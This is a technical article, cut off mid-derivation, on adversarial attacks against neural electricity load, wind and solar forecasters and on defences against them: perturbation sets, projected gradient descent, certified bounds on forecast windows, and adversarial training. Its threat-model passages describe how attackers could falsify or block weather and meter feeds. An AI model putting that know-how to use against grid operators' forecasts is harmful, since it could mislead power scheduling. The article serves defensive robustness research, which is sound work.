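# Adversarial training and certified robustness for energy time-series forecasting models

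## Energy forecasters, adversarial inputs and robustness guarantees

Energy forecasting is the prediction of electricity demand, which the industry calls load, and of wind and solar output, from minutes to several days ahead. Grid operators use load forecasts to choose which power stations will run the next day (unit commitment) and how much each should produce (economic dispatch). Hong and Lee (2026), in *Benchmarking State Space Models, Transformers, and Recurrent Networks for US Grid Forecasting*, add that operators hold more spare capacity ready when they expect larger forecast errors. Solar plants supplied more than 10% of world electricity demand for the first time in 2024, according to Khan, Bakht and colleagues (2026) in *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting*. Solar output varies with cloud cover, so battery schedulers and day-ahead traders need forecasts too.

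Neural networks are now a standard way to make these forecasts. Someone who makes small, carefully chosen changes to the input data can make a network's output very inaccurate, a weakness researchers first studied in image classifiers. Adversarial robustness is a model's resistance to such changes.

### What the models take in and put out

A load forecaster takes in the recent history of load, calendar information such as the hour, the weekday and holidays, and usually the weather. Hong and Lee write the task as

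$$\hat{y}_{t+1:t+W} = f_\theta(x_{t-L+1:t},\; z_{t-L+1:t})$$

where x holds the load of the last L hours, z holds the calendar and weather values, and θ stands for the network's trained weights. The output is a forecast window: the W future time steps that the model predicts together. Hong and Lee used ten days of history (L = 240) and windows of 24 to 168 hours. Many load forecasters also take in weather forecasts for the window itself, since tomorrow's heating and cooling depend on tomorrow's temperature.

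Wind power forecasting models rely more heavily on weather data. Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023) studied two such models in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*. The first takes 12 hours of measured power from a single wind farm and wind-speed forecasts for the next 8 hours, and returns 8 hourly power values. The second predicts wind power for the whole of Germany from maps of forecast wind speed on a 100 × 85 grid. It uses five hours of maps for each hour it predicts, which amounts to 42,500 input values for each output value.

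For solar power, the useful inputs depend on the forecast horizon. Sky cameras help for the next few minutes and satellite images of cloud for the next few hours. Beyond about six hours, most of the skill comes from numerical weather prediction, which simulates the physics of the atmosphere. Khan and colleagues warn that many published solar "forecasts" are actually estimates, because they use the weather measured during the hour whose output they predict. Those models score very well but can't be used to plan ahead.

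The two recurring error measures are MAPE and RMSE. MAPE, the mean absolute percentage error, averages the size of each error as a share of the true value, so it is useless for solar power at night, when the true value is zero. RMSE, the root mean square error, gives large misses more weight, and wind forecasters often state it as a percentage of installed capacity. Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy, by either measure, on untampered inputs.

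Five families of network do most of the work:

- Feedforward networks pass all the inputs at once through layers of weighted sums, with a simple nonlinear function after each layer.
- Convolutional networks slide small filters along a series or across a weather map.
- Recurrent networks, above all the long short-term memory network (LSTM), process one time step after another and carry a memory forward.
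- Transformers compare every time step, or every variable, with every other through a mechanism called attention.
- State-space models such as Mamba also carry a state forward, with an update cheap enough that the cost grows only in proportion to the length of the series.

Transformers currently have the strongest evidence in their favour for load forecasting. *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, July 2026) compared ten methods on 96-hour forecasts for a German transmission area, 200 low-voltage feeders and 287 individual customers in Portugal. The best transformer's forecast error was 8.3%, 6.6% and 10.7% lower, respectively, than that of the best established method. On the Portuguese data, the best transformer was Chronos-2, which was pretrained on many time series, including the training portion of that data. Hertel and colleagues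 acknowledge that the absolute errors are probably lower than they would be in real operation, because the experiments assume that load measurements arrive immediately and use weather data that an operator would not yet have. The ranking is more reliable because every method had the same advantage.

With load history as the only signal, Hong and Lee found that a transformer called PatchTST had the lowest MAPE in 15 of 30 comparisons across US grids, and two state-space models had the lowest in 14 of the others. Adding weather data moved another transformer, iTransformer, ahead of PatchTST. It lowered iTransformer's MAPE by 1.62 percentage points on average and PatchTST's by only 0.52. Hertel and colleagues likewise found that removing weather and calendar inputs raised the error on all three of their datasets. Accuracy therefore depends on data that often comes from outside the operator's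 own systems.

### Adversarial inputs and attackers

An adversarial input is one that an attacker has deliberately altered slightly to change a model's output. For classifiers, Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022) give the usual definition in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, which is an altered input within a small distance ε of the true one that changes the predicted class. A forecast is a number that shifts a little with almost any change to the input, so for forecasters what matters is how far it moves. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) recounts that attack methods were adapted from images mainly by replacing the classification loss with mean squared error, and describes such research on forecasting as recent and still limited.

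Any claim about robustness must specify a perturbation set, which contains all the input changes the attacker is assumed able to make. Its size is called the radius. Heinrich and colleagues let each standardised wind speed change by up to 0.15, or about 0.5 m/s, though choosing a realistic radius is difficult. Attacks within the perturbation set can have different goals. An untargeted attack makes the forecast error as large as possible. A targeted attack steers the forecast towards a chosen pattern, such as a false rise in wind power. A semi-targeted attack worsens the forecast while keeping it within chosen limits, perhaps so that it still looks plausible.

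Attackers usually get in through the data feed. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) let the attacker change only temperature, reasoning that operators guard their trained models but fetch temperatures from outside weather services. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adds smart meters, sensors and third-party feeds as entry points. It also describes flaws in deployed solar inverters, the devices that connect panels to the grid, that let outsiders falsify the measurements.

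A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and trained weights and can compute gradients, which measure how much the error changes when each input changes slightly. A black-box attacker has no access to the weights or gradients. Chen and colleagues describe two methods for this case. The attacker can train a substitute model on similar data and attack that, or query the real model with slightly different inputs and observe how the forecast changes. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) uses the second method. It raises one input slightly, then lowers it, and estimates the gradient from the difference between the two forecasts.

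An attacker's likely access to a forecasting model depends on how the utility runs it. Ma and colleagues consider black-box access the normal case for commercial forecasters such as TimeGPT, which customers can reach only through a paid interface. White-box access becomes possible when a utility runs a model with public weights, or when an insider leaks private ones. Anderson and colleagues agree that black-box attacks are more realistic but argue for testing against white-box attacks anyway, to guard against the worst case.

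### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It extends the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which takes a single step, and its standard account is by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. In the form that Heinrich and colleagues use for forecasts, each step is

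$$x^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^{(k)}}\,\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x^{(k)}),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

Here y is the true value and 𝓛 the error measure. The sign function keeps only the direction of each input's gradient, so every input with a nonzero gradient moves by the same small amount α in the direction that increases the error. Clip then keeps each input within ε of its original value. The attack repeats this many times; Heinrich and colleagues used 100 steps with α = 0.003 and ε = 0.15. The method is called "descent" even though it increases the error, because it is equivalent to descent on the negative of the error.

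For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired false forecast and the plus sign with a minus. This version also suits an attacker acting in real time, who cannot yet know the true load or wind power.

### Empirical robustness and certificates

Empirical robustness is accuracy measured under specific attacks, such as PGD, so it covers only the attacks that the tester tried. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that one can never be certain an attack has found the worst input. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final errors clustered tightly. This is good evidence that the attack is strong, but they add that it does not rule out an isolated point with a much larger error. Anderson and colleagues describe the result as an "arms race", in which new attacks keep defeating published defences.

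A certificate is a proved bound on how far the forecast can move for every input in the perturbation set:

$$|f(x') - f(x)| \le B \quad \text{whenever } |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every input } i$$

The survey *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) also distinguishes empirical defences, which attackers can adapt to, from certified methods, whose guarantees hold against any attack that meets the stated conditions.

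An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case change in a forecast, and a certificate gives an upper bound. If PGD moves a load forecast by 80 MW and a certificate limits the movement to 120 MW, the true worst case lies between the two. A certified limit of 30,000 MW on a grid whose load never exceeds 10,000 MW would be vacuous, meaning true but useless. Certificates also don't measure accuracy. A model that returns the same number every day has a perfect certificate, with B = 0, but forecasts badly, so a bound means little without the model's clean accuracy.

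### The worst case of a linear forecaster

The exact worst case for a linear forecaster can be worked out in one line of algebra. The model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so its forecast is w·x, sometimes plus a constant. Such models are in use. Hertel and colleagues included one in their benchmark, and on all three datasets it beat a baseline that repeats the last comparable day.

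Let the attacker change each input by some δᵢ no larger than ε in either direction. The forecast shifts by

$$w\cdot\delta = \sum_i w_i\delta_i \;\le\; \sum_i |w_i|\,|\delta_i| \;\le\; \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

The attacker reaches this limit by raising every input with a positive weight by ε and lowering every input with a negative weight by ε. The largest shift is therefore exactly ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For example, if w = (0.6, 0.3, −0.1) and ε = 0.05, the absolute weights sum to 1.0, so the largest shift is 0.05. The input change (+0.05, +0.05, −0.05) produces this shift, as 0.03 + 0.015 + 0.005.

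Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, prove the matching result for the error. The worst-case error is the clean error plus the largest shift, because the attacker pushes the forecast further in the direction in which it is already wrong. In this example, a clean error of 0.02 becomes 0.07. Their formula also covers other ways of measuring the radius. If the attacker has a budget of 0.05 for the Euclidean length of the whole change, the Euclidean length of the weights replaces their absolute sum, and the largest shift falls to about 0.034. A radius therefore doesn't fully define the attack unless its norm is also given.

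Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a forecaster uses 240 past hours, each with a weight of size 0.02. Changing each hour's value by 0.01 can then shift the forecast by 0.048. Random errors of the same size mostly cancel and typically shift it by about 0.003. A model that handles meter noise well can therefore still be easy to attack.

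Even for a linear model, adding up the worst cases for each hour of a forecast can overstate what any single attack achieves, because each hour has its own weights. Suppose the weights above belong to the first hour and the second hour has weights (0.5, −0.2, 0.3). The second hour's worst case is also 0.05, but the input change that does the most damage to the first hour shifts the second by 0.025 − 0.01 − 0.015 = 0.

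### Why networks have no such formula

A neural network puts nonlinear functions between its weighted sums. The most common, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so each unit is either on or off. While the pattern of on and off units stays fixed, the network behaves as a linear model and the rule above applies. But the pattern can change inside the perturbation set, so the rule may not hold across the whole set.

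A forecaster with a single unit shows this. It returns 1,000 MW plus 40 MW for every degree above 18 °C, roughly where Hong and Lee place the start of cooling demand. The forecast temperature is 17.5 °C and the true load turns out to be 1,000 MW. The unit is off at 17.5 °C, so the slope is zero and the linear rule predicts no shift. An attacker allowed one degree can raise the temperature to 18.5 °C and the forecast to 1,020 MW. PGD started from 17.5 °C also misses this attack because the gradient there is zero, but PGD started from a random point above 18 °C finds it.

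Researchers disagree about how much this matters in large networks. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial inputs to networks being too linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured nonlinearity directly and found a significant amount even within small perturbations, with more along the attack direction than along random ones. On that evidence, a linear formula taken at the original input can guide an attacker well but cannot guarantee robustness.

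Checking every ReLU activation pattern would give the exact answer, but a network with n ReLU units has up to 2ⁿ patterns, each a separate linear problem (*Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, 2017). For 300 units that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. An efficient search avoids most of them, and the same paper reports proofs for 300-unit networks in an aircraft collision-avoidance system. But *Reluplex* (2017) shows that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on every network as size grows. LSTMs and transformers are harder still because they multiply signals together and cannot be split into linear pieces.

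Researchers have responded in three ways. Adversarial training runs an attack such as PGD during training and fits the model to the altered inputs, which can improve empirical robustness but provides no guarantee. Randomized smoothing replaces the network's forecast with the mean or median of its outputs over many noisy copies of the input, which limits how quickly the forecast can change as the input changes. Bound propagation carries lower and upper limits on the inputs through the network, layer by layer, to get limits on the forecast. These limits are always valid but can be too wide to be useful.

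## Writing the robustness requirement for a forecast window

A robustness requirement pairs a condition on the inputs with a condition on the output. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) uses the terms precondition and postcondition. For a forecaster, the precondition is that the altered input x′ lies in the perturbation set S(x) around the true input x. The postcondition limits how far the forecast moves:

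$$x' \in S(x) \;\Rightarrow\; |f_h(x') - f_h(x)| \le B_h \quad \text{for } h = 1,\dots,W$$

The requirement sets a limit B_h on how far f_h, the forecast for hour h of the window, may move when the input x is replaced by any input in the set S(x). For example, a grid operator might want no hour of tomorrow's load forecast to move by more than 300 MW when someone changes each forecast temperature by up to 1 °C and nothing else. An engineer who trains a model against attacks searches S(x) for the worst input, and one who proves a bound has to cover all of S(x), so both need an exact definition.

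### Which inputs an attacker can change

Calendar inputs belong outside the perturbation set. Xu and Teng (2023), in *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting*, point out that the operator can easily obtain and check the month, date and time, so forging them would achieve nothing. Six of their load forecaster's 12 inputs encode the calendar, and the other six (air pressure, cloud cover, humidity, temperature, wind direction and wind speed) are open to attack.

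The sun's position is equally safe, because the forecaster can compute it from the date and location. *Robustness of Deep Learning Models for PV Power Forecasting* (Chen, Zhao and Chen, 2026) tests solar forecasters against weather-forecast errors by adding errors only to sunlight and temperature. It changes the total sunlight reaching flat ground, then recomputes the direct and diffuse parts from the new total. Changing all three values separately could produce a physically impossible combination, which a consistency check might catch.

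Other impossible values also reveal an attack. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) describes an attack on an electricity price forecaster whose inputs include solar, wind and load forecasts. The attack's last step removes any solar output it has added at night and sets negative load or generation to zero. An engineer can build the same rules into S(x). A proof can safely omit them, because a bound over a larger set also holds for every subset, though it may be wider than necessary. An attack test should include them, because otherwise it can count failures that occur only on inputs a real attacker wouldn't use, such as solar output at midnight.

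The perturbation set should include the measured history if an attacker could reach the meters. Heinrich and colleagues altered only wind speeds, although one of their models also takes measured power as input. Protecting the series being forecast may not be enough if the model also uses other series. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Liu, Park and colleagues, 2022) defines an attack that alters a few related series and leaves the target series untouched. On a grid, an attacker could change one substation's forecast by falsifying its neighbours' meter readings.

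An attacker may also see only part of the data. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who knows the model but sees only a rolling buffer of recent household power readings, and who alters fewer than 10% of time steps as the data arrive. A certificate for all changes of a given size also covers this attacker's changes of that size. An attack test that gives the attacker all the data may overstate the damage this attacker could do.

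### How to measure the change

Let δ = x′ − x be the change to the inputs the attacker can reach. The common limits are:

| Limit | Condition | Attacker it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Per entry | every \|δᵢ\| ≤ ε | shifts every value slightly, staying under a range check |
| Total energy | √(Σ δᵢ²) ≤ ε | trades a large change in one hour for small ones elsewhere |
| Total absolute change | Σ \|δᵢ\| ≤ ε | stays under a check on average deviation |
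| Few time steps | at most k steps change | has brief access to a data stream |
| Few series | at most κ series change, each entry by at most η | controls some meters or weather stations |
| Blocked features | at most β inputs lose their true value | jams or delays a feed |

"Energy" here means the sum of squares, as in signal processing, not megawatt-hours. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, match the norm to the operator's data checks. Checks for single outliers limit the largest change, and checks on averages limit the mean change.

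The gap between per-entry and Euclidean limits widens as the number of inputs grows. With 24 hourly temperatures, a per-entry limit of 1 °C lets the attacker shift every hour by a full degree, a change with a Euclidean length of √24, or about 4.9 °C. A Euclidean limit of 1 °C lets the attacker shift one hour by a degree or all 24 by only 0.2 °C. Randomized smoothing usually gives its guarantees in the Euclidean norm, so its radii overstate the protection against an attacker who can shift the whole day.

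### Converting the radius to physical units

Engineers usually train networks on rescaled inputs, and a radius in rescaled units means little to an operator. For an input standardised with standard deviation σ, a radius of ε is a physical change of ε × σ. For an input scaled to run from 0 to 1, the physical change is ε × (maximum − minimum).

The wind study by Heinrich and colleagues shows how to justify a radius physically. They chose a limit of 0.15 (about 0.5 m/s, so σ is roughly 3.3 m/s) because a wind change of that size alters the true output of a common turbine, the Enercon E-115, by at most 10% of its rated power, even at the steepest point of its power curve. The 10% figure can also be used to judge forecast changes, because a forecast that moves by more than 10% of capacity changes more than the turbines' output would.

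Xu and Teng consider any radius above 0.2 unrealistic for inputs scaled to between 0 and 1. Even 0.2 is large, since it allows a change of 20 percentage points in cloud cover, 72° in wind direction, or 9 °C in temperature if the data range from −5 to 40 °C. Setting a separate radius for each feature, in that feature's own units, avoids this problem.

Natural variation is one guide to the size of the radius. Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, attacked GenCast, Google's AI weather model, with changes that averaged zero and had a smaller spread than the expected variation in each weather variable. Even under theoretically ideal conditions, detection succeeded less than 3.1% of the time. This supports setting the radius at about the size of ordinary forecast and measurement error, since attacks of that size can go undetected.

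For solar power the radius should vary by hour. The solar tests by Chen and colleagues scale the error to the sunlight expected under a clear sky and enlarge it under cloud, using error statistics from a US weather model. Their errors are random, but the same scaling works as a limit on an attacker:

$$|G'_t - G_t| \le r\,G^{\mathrm{cs}}_t\,\big(1 + a(1-K_t)\big), \qquad G'_t \ge 0$$

Here G is the forecast sunlight, Gᶜˢ is its clear-sky value, K is the ratio of the two, r is the basic radius and a sets how much cloud enlarges it. With r = 0.1, a = 0.5 and a clear-sky value of 900 W/m² at noon, the attacker can change the input by up to 90 W/m² on a clear day and up to 117 W/m² when cloud cuts sunlight to 40% of its clear-sky value. At night the limit is zero. For temperature, which varies more smoothly, the attack adds an error in degrees.

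Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026) argue in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* that norm-bounded perturbations lack physical meaning, whatever their radius. They want tests defined by quantities a domain expert recognises, such as the size and duration of a shock or the rate of sensor failure. Stating the radius in physical units answers part of this objection. The paper also criticises PGD for producing scattered changes with no onset, peak or decay. This criticism is fair for attack tests but weaker for certificates, because a certificate with a limit of 1 °C on each hourly value covers a sensor that drifts upwards by a degree over the day, along with every other pattern within that limit.

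The objection is strongest for events like Winter Storm Uri, which brought record heating demand and simultaneous sensor outages to Texas in February 2021. Demand itself changed, so a guarantee that small input changes move the forecast only slightly would not have made the forecast accurate.

### Blocked features

An attacker who blocks a measurement needs less access than one who falsifies it. Xu and Teng note that falsifying data means intercepting a message, altering it and sending it on, whereas a blocked message only has to fail to arrive. The operator's software then fills the gap with a substitute value c:

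$$x'_j = m_j x_j + (1-m_j)\,c_j, \qquad m_j \in \{0,1\}, \qquad \sum_j (1-m_j) \le \beta$$

The mask m is 0 for a blocked input and 1 for every other input, and the sum runs over the inputs the attacker can block. The radius is now β, a count of blocked inputs. The change to any one input can be large, since it equals the distance between the true value and its substitute.

When an input is blocked, the requirement must use the same substitute value as the operator's software. Xu and Teng tried zeros and averages, and zeros changed the forecast more. When inputs are scaled from 0 to 1, zero is the lowest value in the data, so blocking the temperature on a July afternoon replaces it with the coldest temperature recorded. In wind forecasting, the industry's standard practice is to repeat the last measured value, according to *Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions for Robust and Adaptive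 Energy Forecasting* (Stratigakos and Andrianesis, 2025). The paper's uncertainty set also limits the number of missing features and treats calendar variables as always available. Because equipment failures and late data create the same gaps, a guarantee for this set also covers ordinary outages.

This set is finite, unlike the others. Xu and Teng's six weather inputs give 2⁶ = 64 possible masks, so an operator can run the forecaster on all of them and find the exact worst case. With 100 inputs and up to five of them blocked, there are about 79 million masks, and the search needs a more efficient method. For ReLU networks, Xu and Teng use mixed-integer programming, which handles yes-or-no choices exactly but can be slow.

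### Limits on hours, energy, peaks and ramps

Write d_h = f_h(x′) − f_h(x) for the shift in hour h, and Δt for the length of a time step in hours. Each of these limits must hold for every x′ in S(x):

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{hour } k: &\quad |d_k| \le B_k \\
\text{energy over the window}: &\quad \Delta t\,\Big|\sum_h d_h\Big| \le B_E \\
\text{peak}: &\quad \Big|\max_h f_h(x') - \max_h f_h(x)\Big| \le B_P \\
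\text{ramp from hour } a \text{ to hour } b: &\quad |d_b - d_a| \le B_R \\
\text{any weighted sum}: &\quad \Big|\sum_h c_h d_h\Big| \le B_c
\end{aligned}$$

The hour, energy and ramp limits are special cases of the weighted sum. For a ramp, c is +1 in the later hour, −1 in the earlier one and 0 elsewhere. With hourly prices as the weights, the sum becomes the change in the forecast cost of the day's electricity. *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (2025) gives the matching verification problem, which is to find the smallest value of cᵀf(x) over all inputs within the radius and compare it with a threshold. Solving it once with c and once with −c checks both the lower and upper limits.

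The limits on upward and downward changes to a forecast should often differ. As *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) explains, a utility that over-forecasts load commits generation it does not need, while one that under-forecasts has to find extra capacity. An operator may therefore allow a load forecast to rise by 400 MW but fall by only 150 MW. For wind and solar, over-forecasting is the more dangerous error because the operator has to replace the missing power.

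The peaks of two series can differ by no more than their largest hourly difference. If an attack changes each hour of a forecast by at most 300 MW, it therefore changes the peak by at most 300 MW. This holds even though an attack can change which hour is highest, which means the peak is not a weighted sum of the hourly values.

A cap on the peak holds when every hour stays under the cap. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) shows how to combine a list of conditions like this into a single output. An extra final layer computes the margin for each condition, and a pooling step takes the smallest margin, which is positive only if every condition holds.

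The hour of the peak can matter as well as its height. *Electricity Load and Peak Forecasting* (2023) defines peak forecasting as predicting both. The peak stays at hour p if f_p(x′) − f_h(x′) > 0 for every other hour h, the same condition that keeps an image classifier on its original label. If the two highest hours in an evening forecast are only 20 MW apart, a tiny change in the input can change which is higher, so a limit on timing makes sense only when there is a clear peak.

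Ramps matter because power stations and batteries can change output only so fast. *Final 2027 Flexible Capacity Needs Assessment*, a May 2026 filing by CAISO, the grid operator for most of California, bases each month's need for flexible capacity on the largest three-hour rise in net load (load minus wind and solar output) plus a reserve. The planning figure for March 2027 is 30,378 MW. Forecasts also matter in daily operation. *Duration-Aware Ramp Adequacy Screening* (2026) attributes the need for ramping reserve to changes in net load and uncertainty in forecasting it.

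Hourly limits control ramps poorly. Suppose an attack can move each hour of a load forecast by at most 3% of a 10,000 MW base, or 300 MW. If it lowers the first hour of a ramp by 300 MW and raises the last by 300 MW, the ramp changes by 600 MW, or 6% of the base. If the forecast rise is 1,200 MW over three hours, the ramp could be off by half in either direction.

A direct bound on the ramp can be much tighter than the sum of the two hourly bounds, because the same altered input has to produce both shifts. In the earlier linear example, with weights (0.6, 0.3, −0.1) and (0.5, −0.2, 0.3), each hour's forecast can shift by up to 0.05, so adding the two gives a ramp bound of 0.10. The ramp is itself a linear forecast with weights (−0.1, −0.5, 0.4). Their absolute values sum to 1.0, so the ramp can shift by at most 0.05.

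The same applies to energy, where the summed weights are (1.1, 0.1, 0.2) and the two-hour total can shift by at most 0.07. For a neural network, the engineer adds the ramp or the total as an output before computing the bound, because computing separate limits for each hour and combining them afterwards loses the link between the hours. A ramp limit can't replace the hourly limits, because an attack that raises every hourly forecast by 2,000 MW leaves every ramp unchanged.

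### Movement and error

All these limits concern movement away from the clean forecast. An operator ultimately cares about error against the true value y, which is a different quantity:

$$\text{stability: } |f_h(x') - f_h(x)| \le B_h \qquad\qquad \text{error: } |f_h(x') - y_h| \le E_h$$

Only the stability bound is available when the forecast is issued, because nobody knows tomorrow's load yet. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) centres its certificate on the model's own prediction for this reason. The certificate applies to a model with a single output, so a forecaster would need a separate one for each hour or weighted sum of hours. Among published attack results, Xu and Teng report how far an attack moves the forecast from its clean value, while Heinrich and colleagues report error against measured power, so their percentages are not comparable.

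The triangle inequality links the two:

$$|f_h(x') - y_h| \;\le\; |f_h(x') - f_h(x)| + |f_h(x) - y_h| \;\le\; B_h + |f_h(x) - y_h|$$

If an attack can move the forecast by up to 300 MW and the clean forecast is wrong by 200 MW, the error under attack is at most 500 MW. The true value stays fixed because falsifying a weather feed does not change the weather. The bound can be loose when an attack can move the forecast further in one direction than the other. Suppose the clean forecast is 200 MW too low, and an attack can raise it by 300 MW but lower it by only 50 MW. The worst error is then 250 MW, half the 500 MW bound.

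RMSE obeys the same inequality, so a model's RMSE under attack is at most its clean RMSE plus the root mean square of its movement bounds. The rise in RMSE under attack is also a lower bound on the root-mean-square movement of the forecasts. Heinrich and colleagues' national wind model, trained in the ordinary way, had an RMSE of 5.24% of installed capacity on clean data and 46.18% under attack, so its forecasts must have moved by at least 40.94% of capacity in root-mean-square terms, about four times what the turbine curve would justify.

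A movement limit can also be too strict. In the earlier example, demand rises by 40 MW for every degree above 18 °C. A forecaster limited to moving 10 MW per degree will under-react to real weather changes and lose clean accuracy. A sensible limit is at least as large as the amount demand really changes when the input changes by the radius.

### One forecast or a whole test set

A certificate for one input covers only changes around that input. The operator can compute one for each new forecast, or an engineer can try to prove a global bound, which holds around every possible input. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022) argues for global bounds because future inputs are unknown and certifying each one as it arrives takes too long in most practical systems. Time is less of a constraint for a day-ahead load forecast, which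 may go out once a day, than for a wind forecast that a control room refreshes every 15 minutes.

The two kinds of proof also need different queries. When x is known, f(x) is a fixed number, so the verifier only has to analyse f(x′). For a global bound, both x and x′ vary, so the query must contain the network twice. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), the new version of a standard language for such queries, allows this.

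Researchers often summarise many single-input certificates as the share of test inputs that meet a chosen limit T:

$$\text{certified share} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,n : B(x_n) \le T\,\}$$

*GeoCert* (2026) reports a similar "certification rate", but its certificates cover whether forecasts satisfy set constraints, so the rate does not measure how much forecasts move. A certified share describes the test set and guarantees nothing about tomorrow's input. An uncertified input is not necessarily vulnerable, because the proof method may have been too loose. It helps to know which inputs fail certification, since a model certified on 95% of days could still fail on every heatwave. Certificates from randomized smoothing have a small chance of being wrong, which adds up over the hours of a window.

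The share also depends on what counts as one input. If 98% of individual hours meet their limits, the failures could be confined to 2% of days or spread over as many as 48%. An operator who schedules a whole day at once should count a day as certified only when all 24 hours pass.

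## How to train a forecaster adversarially

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the smallest average error on recorded data. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the smallest average worst-case error, where the worst case covers every input in the perturbation set S(x). Heinrich and colleagues take the objective from Mądry and colleagues:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y\big)\Big]$$

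In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the altered input that causes the largest error while the weights are fixed. In the outer minimisation, the engineer looks for weights that make this worst-case error small. Neither problem can be solved exactly for a typical network, so training alternates between approximate solutions to the two.

### The training loop

1. Draw a batch of past forecast windows, each with its inputs x and the load or power y that followed.
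2. Run PGD on each window against the current weights. Leave the inputs the attacker can't reach, such as the calendar, unchanged. After each step, clip the others to the radius and to physically possible values.
3. Hold the altered inputs x* fixed and compute the error of f(x*) against the true y.
4. Change the weights by one gradient step that reduces this error.
5. Draw the next batch and repeat.

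The target in step 3 is the true value, which the attack leaves unchanged. Step 2 has to run again for every batch. Heinrich and colleagues regenerated the perturbations in each iteration so that they always fitted the current weights. If an engineer instead attacks a finished model once and adds the results to the training data, the new model learns to resist attacks designed for the old model rather than for itself.

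### Danskin's theorem

Step 4 treats x* as a constant, although the worst input depends on the weights. A 1967 result, Danskin's theorem, justifies this. Let φ(θ) be the worst-case error for one window. If there is a single worst input x*, then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x^*),\,y\big)$$

A small change in the weights affects φ directly, through the forecast at the worst input x*, and indirectly, by moving x*. The indirect effect is zero to first order because x* already maximises the error, so shifting it slightly can barely increase the error.

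The version of the theorem in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) requires a closed and bounded perturbation set and an error that is smooth and convex in the weights. A perturbation set with a fixed radius is closed and bounded, but a neural network's error is not convex in its weights. Mądry and colleagues use a version that requires the error only to be smooth. ReLU networks don't quite meet that condition, but the group found that training still worked reliably.

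A subtler problem is that a gradient step computed at one worst-case input can increase the worst-case error when another input ties with it. Take a forecaster with one weight, f(x) = wx, and a single data point with x = 1 and y = 1. At w = 1 the forecast is exact, and an attacker who can change x by up to 0.1 causes an error of 0.1 by either raising or lowering it fully. A gradient step computed at the raised input lowers w, and one computed at the lowered input raises it. Either step increases the worst-case error, for example to 0.118 at w = 0.98 or 0.122 at w = 1.02, and no step size avoids this because w = 1 is already the best weight.

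Latorre et al. (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showed that Mądry and colleagues had overlooked such cases when they concluded that the gradient at any worst input gives a direction of improvement. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that the best direction depends on all the worst inputs together. In the example, averaging the two gradients with weights of 45% and 55% gives zero, which correctly leaves w unchanged. Latorre et al. propose a method that combines several worst inputs in this way. On a standard image dataset, it gained robustness faster early in training and was more stable than PGD training. But PGD training did better on ReLU networks with batch normalisation, a common rescaling of each layer's signals, and current theory doesn't explain why, so PGD remains the sensible default.

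An approximate inner search causes more trouble than ties do. The error that PGD finds is a lower bound on the true worst case, so reducing it doesn't guarantee that the worst case falls. (Certified training minimises a provable upper bound instead.) The search can also stop at a point where the gradient with respect to the weight is zero, so training can't proceed. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example with a single ReLU unit, and the one-unit load forecaster described earlier fails in the same way. When PGD gets stuck at 17.5 °C, the error is zero and the weights don't change, whereas a gradient step at the true worst input would reduce the slope.

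*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to an inexact search, but reports that adversarial training still works well in practice, at least against the type of perturbation used in training.

### Why training shrinks the weights of a linear model

The inner maximisation has an exact solution for a linear forecaster, which shows what adversarial training does to a model. Let r = w·x + b − y be the clean error, or residual. By the earlier rule for linear forecasters, an attack δ with a per-entry radius ε can add at most ε‖w‖₁ to the size of this error, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The worst-case squared error is therefore:

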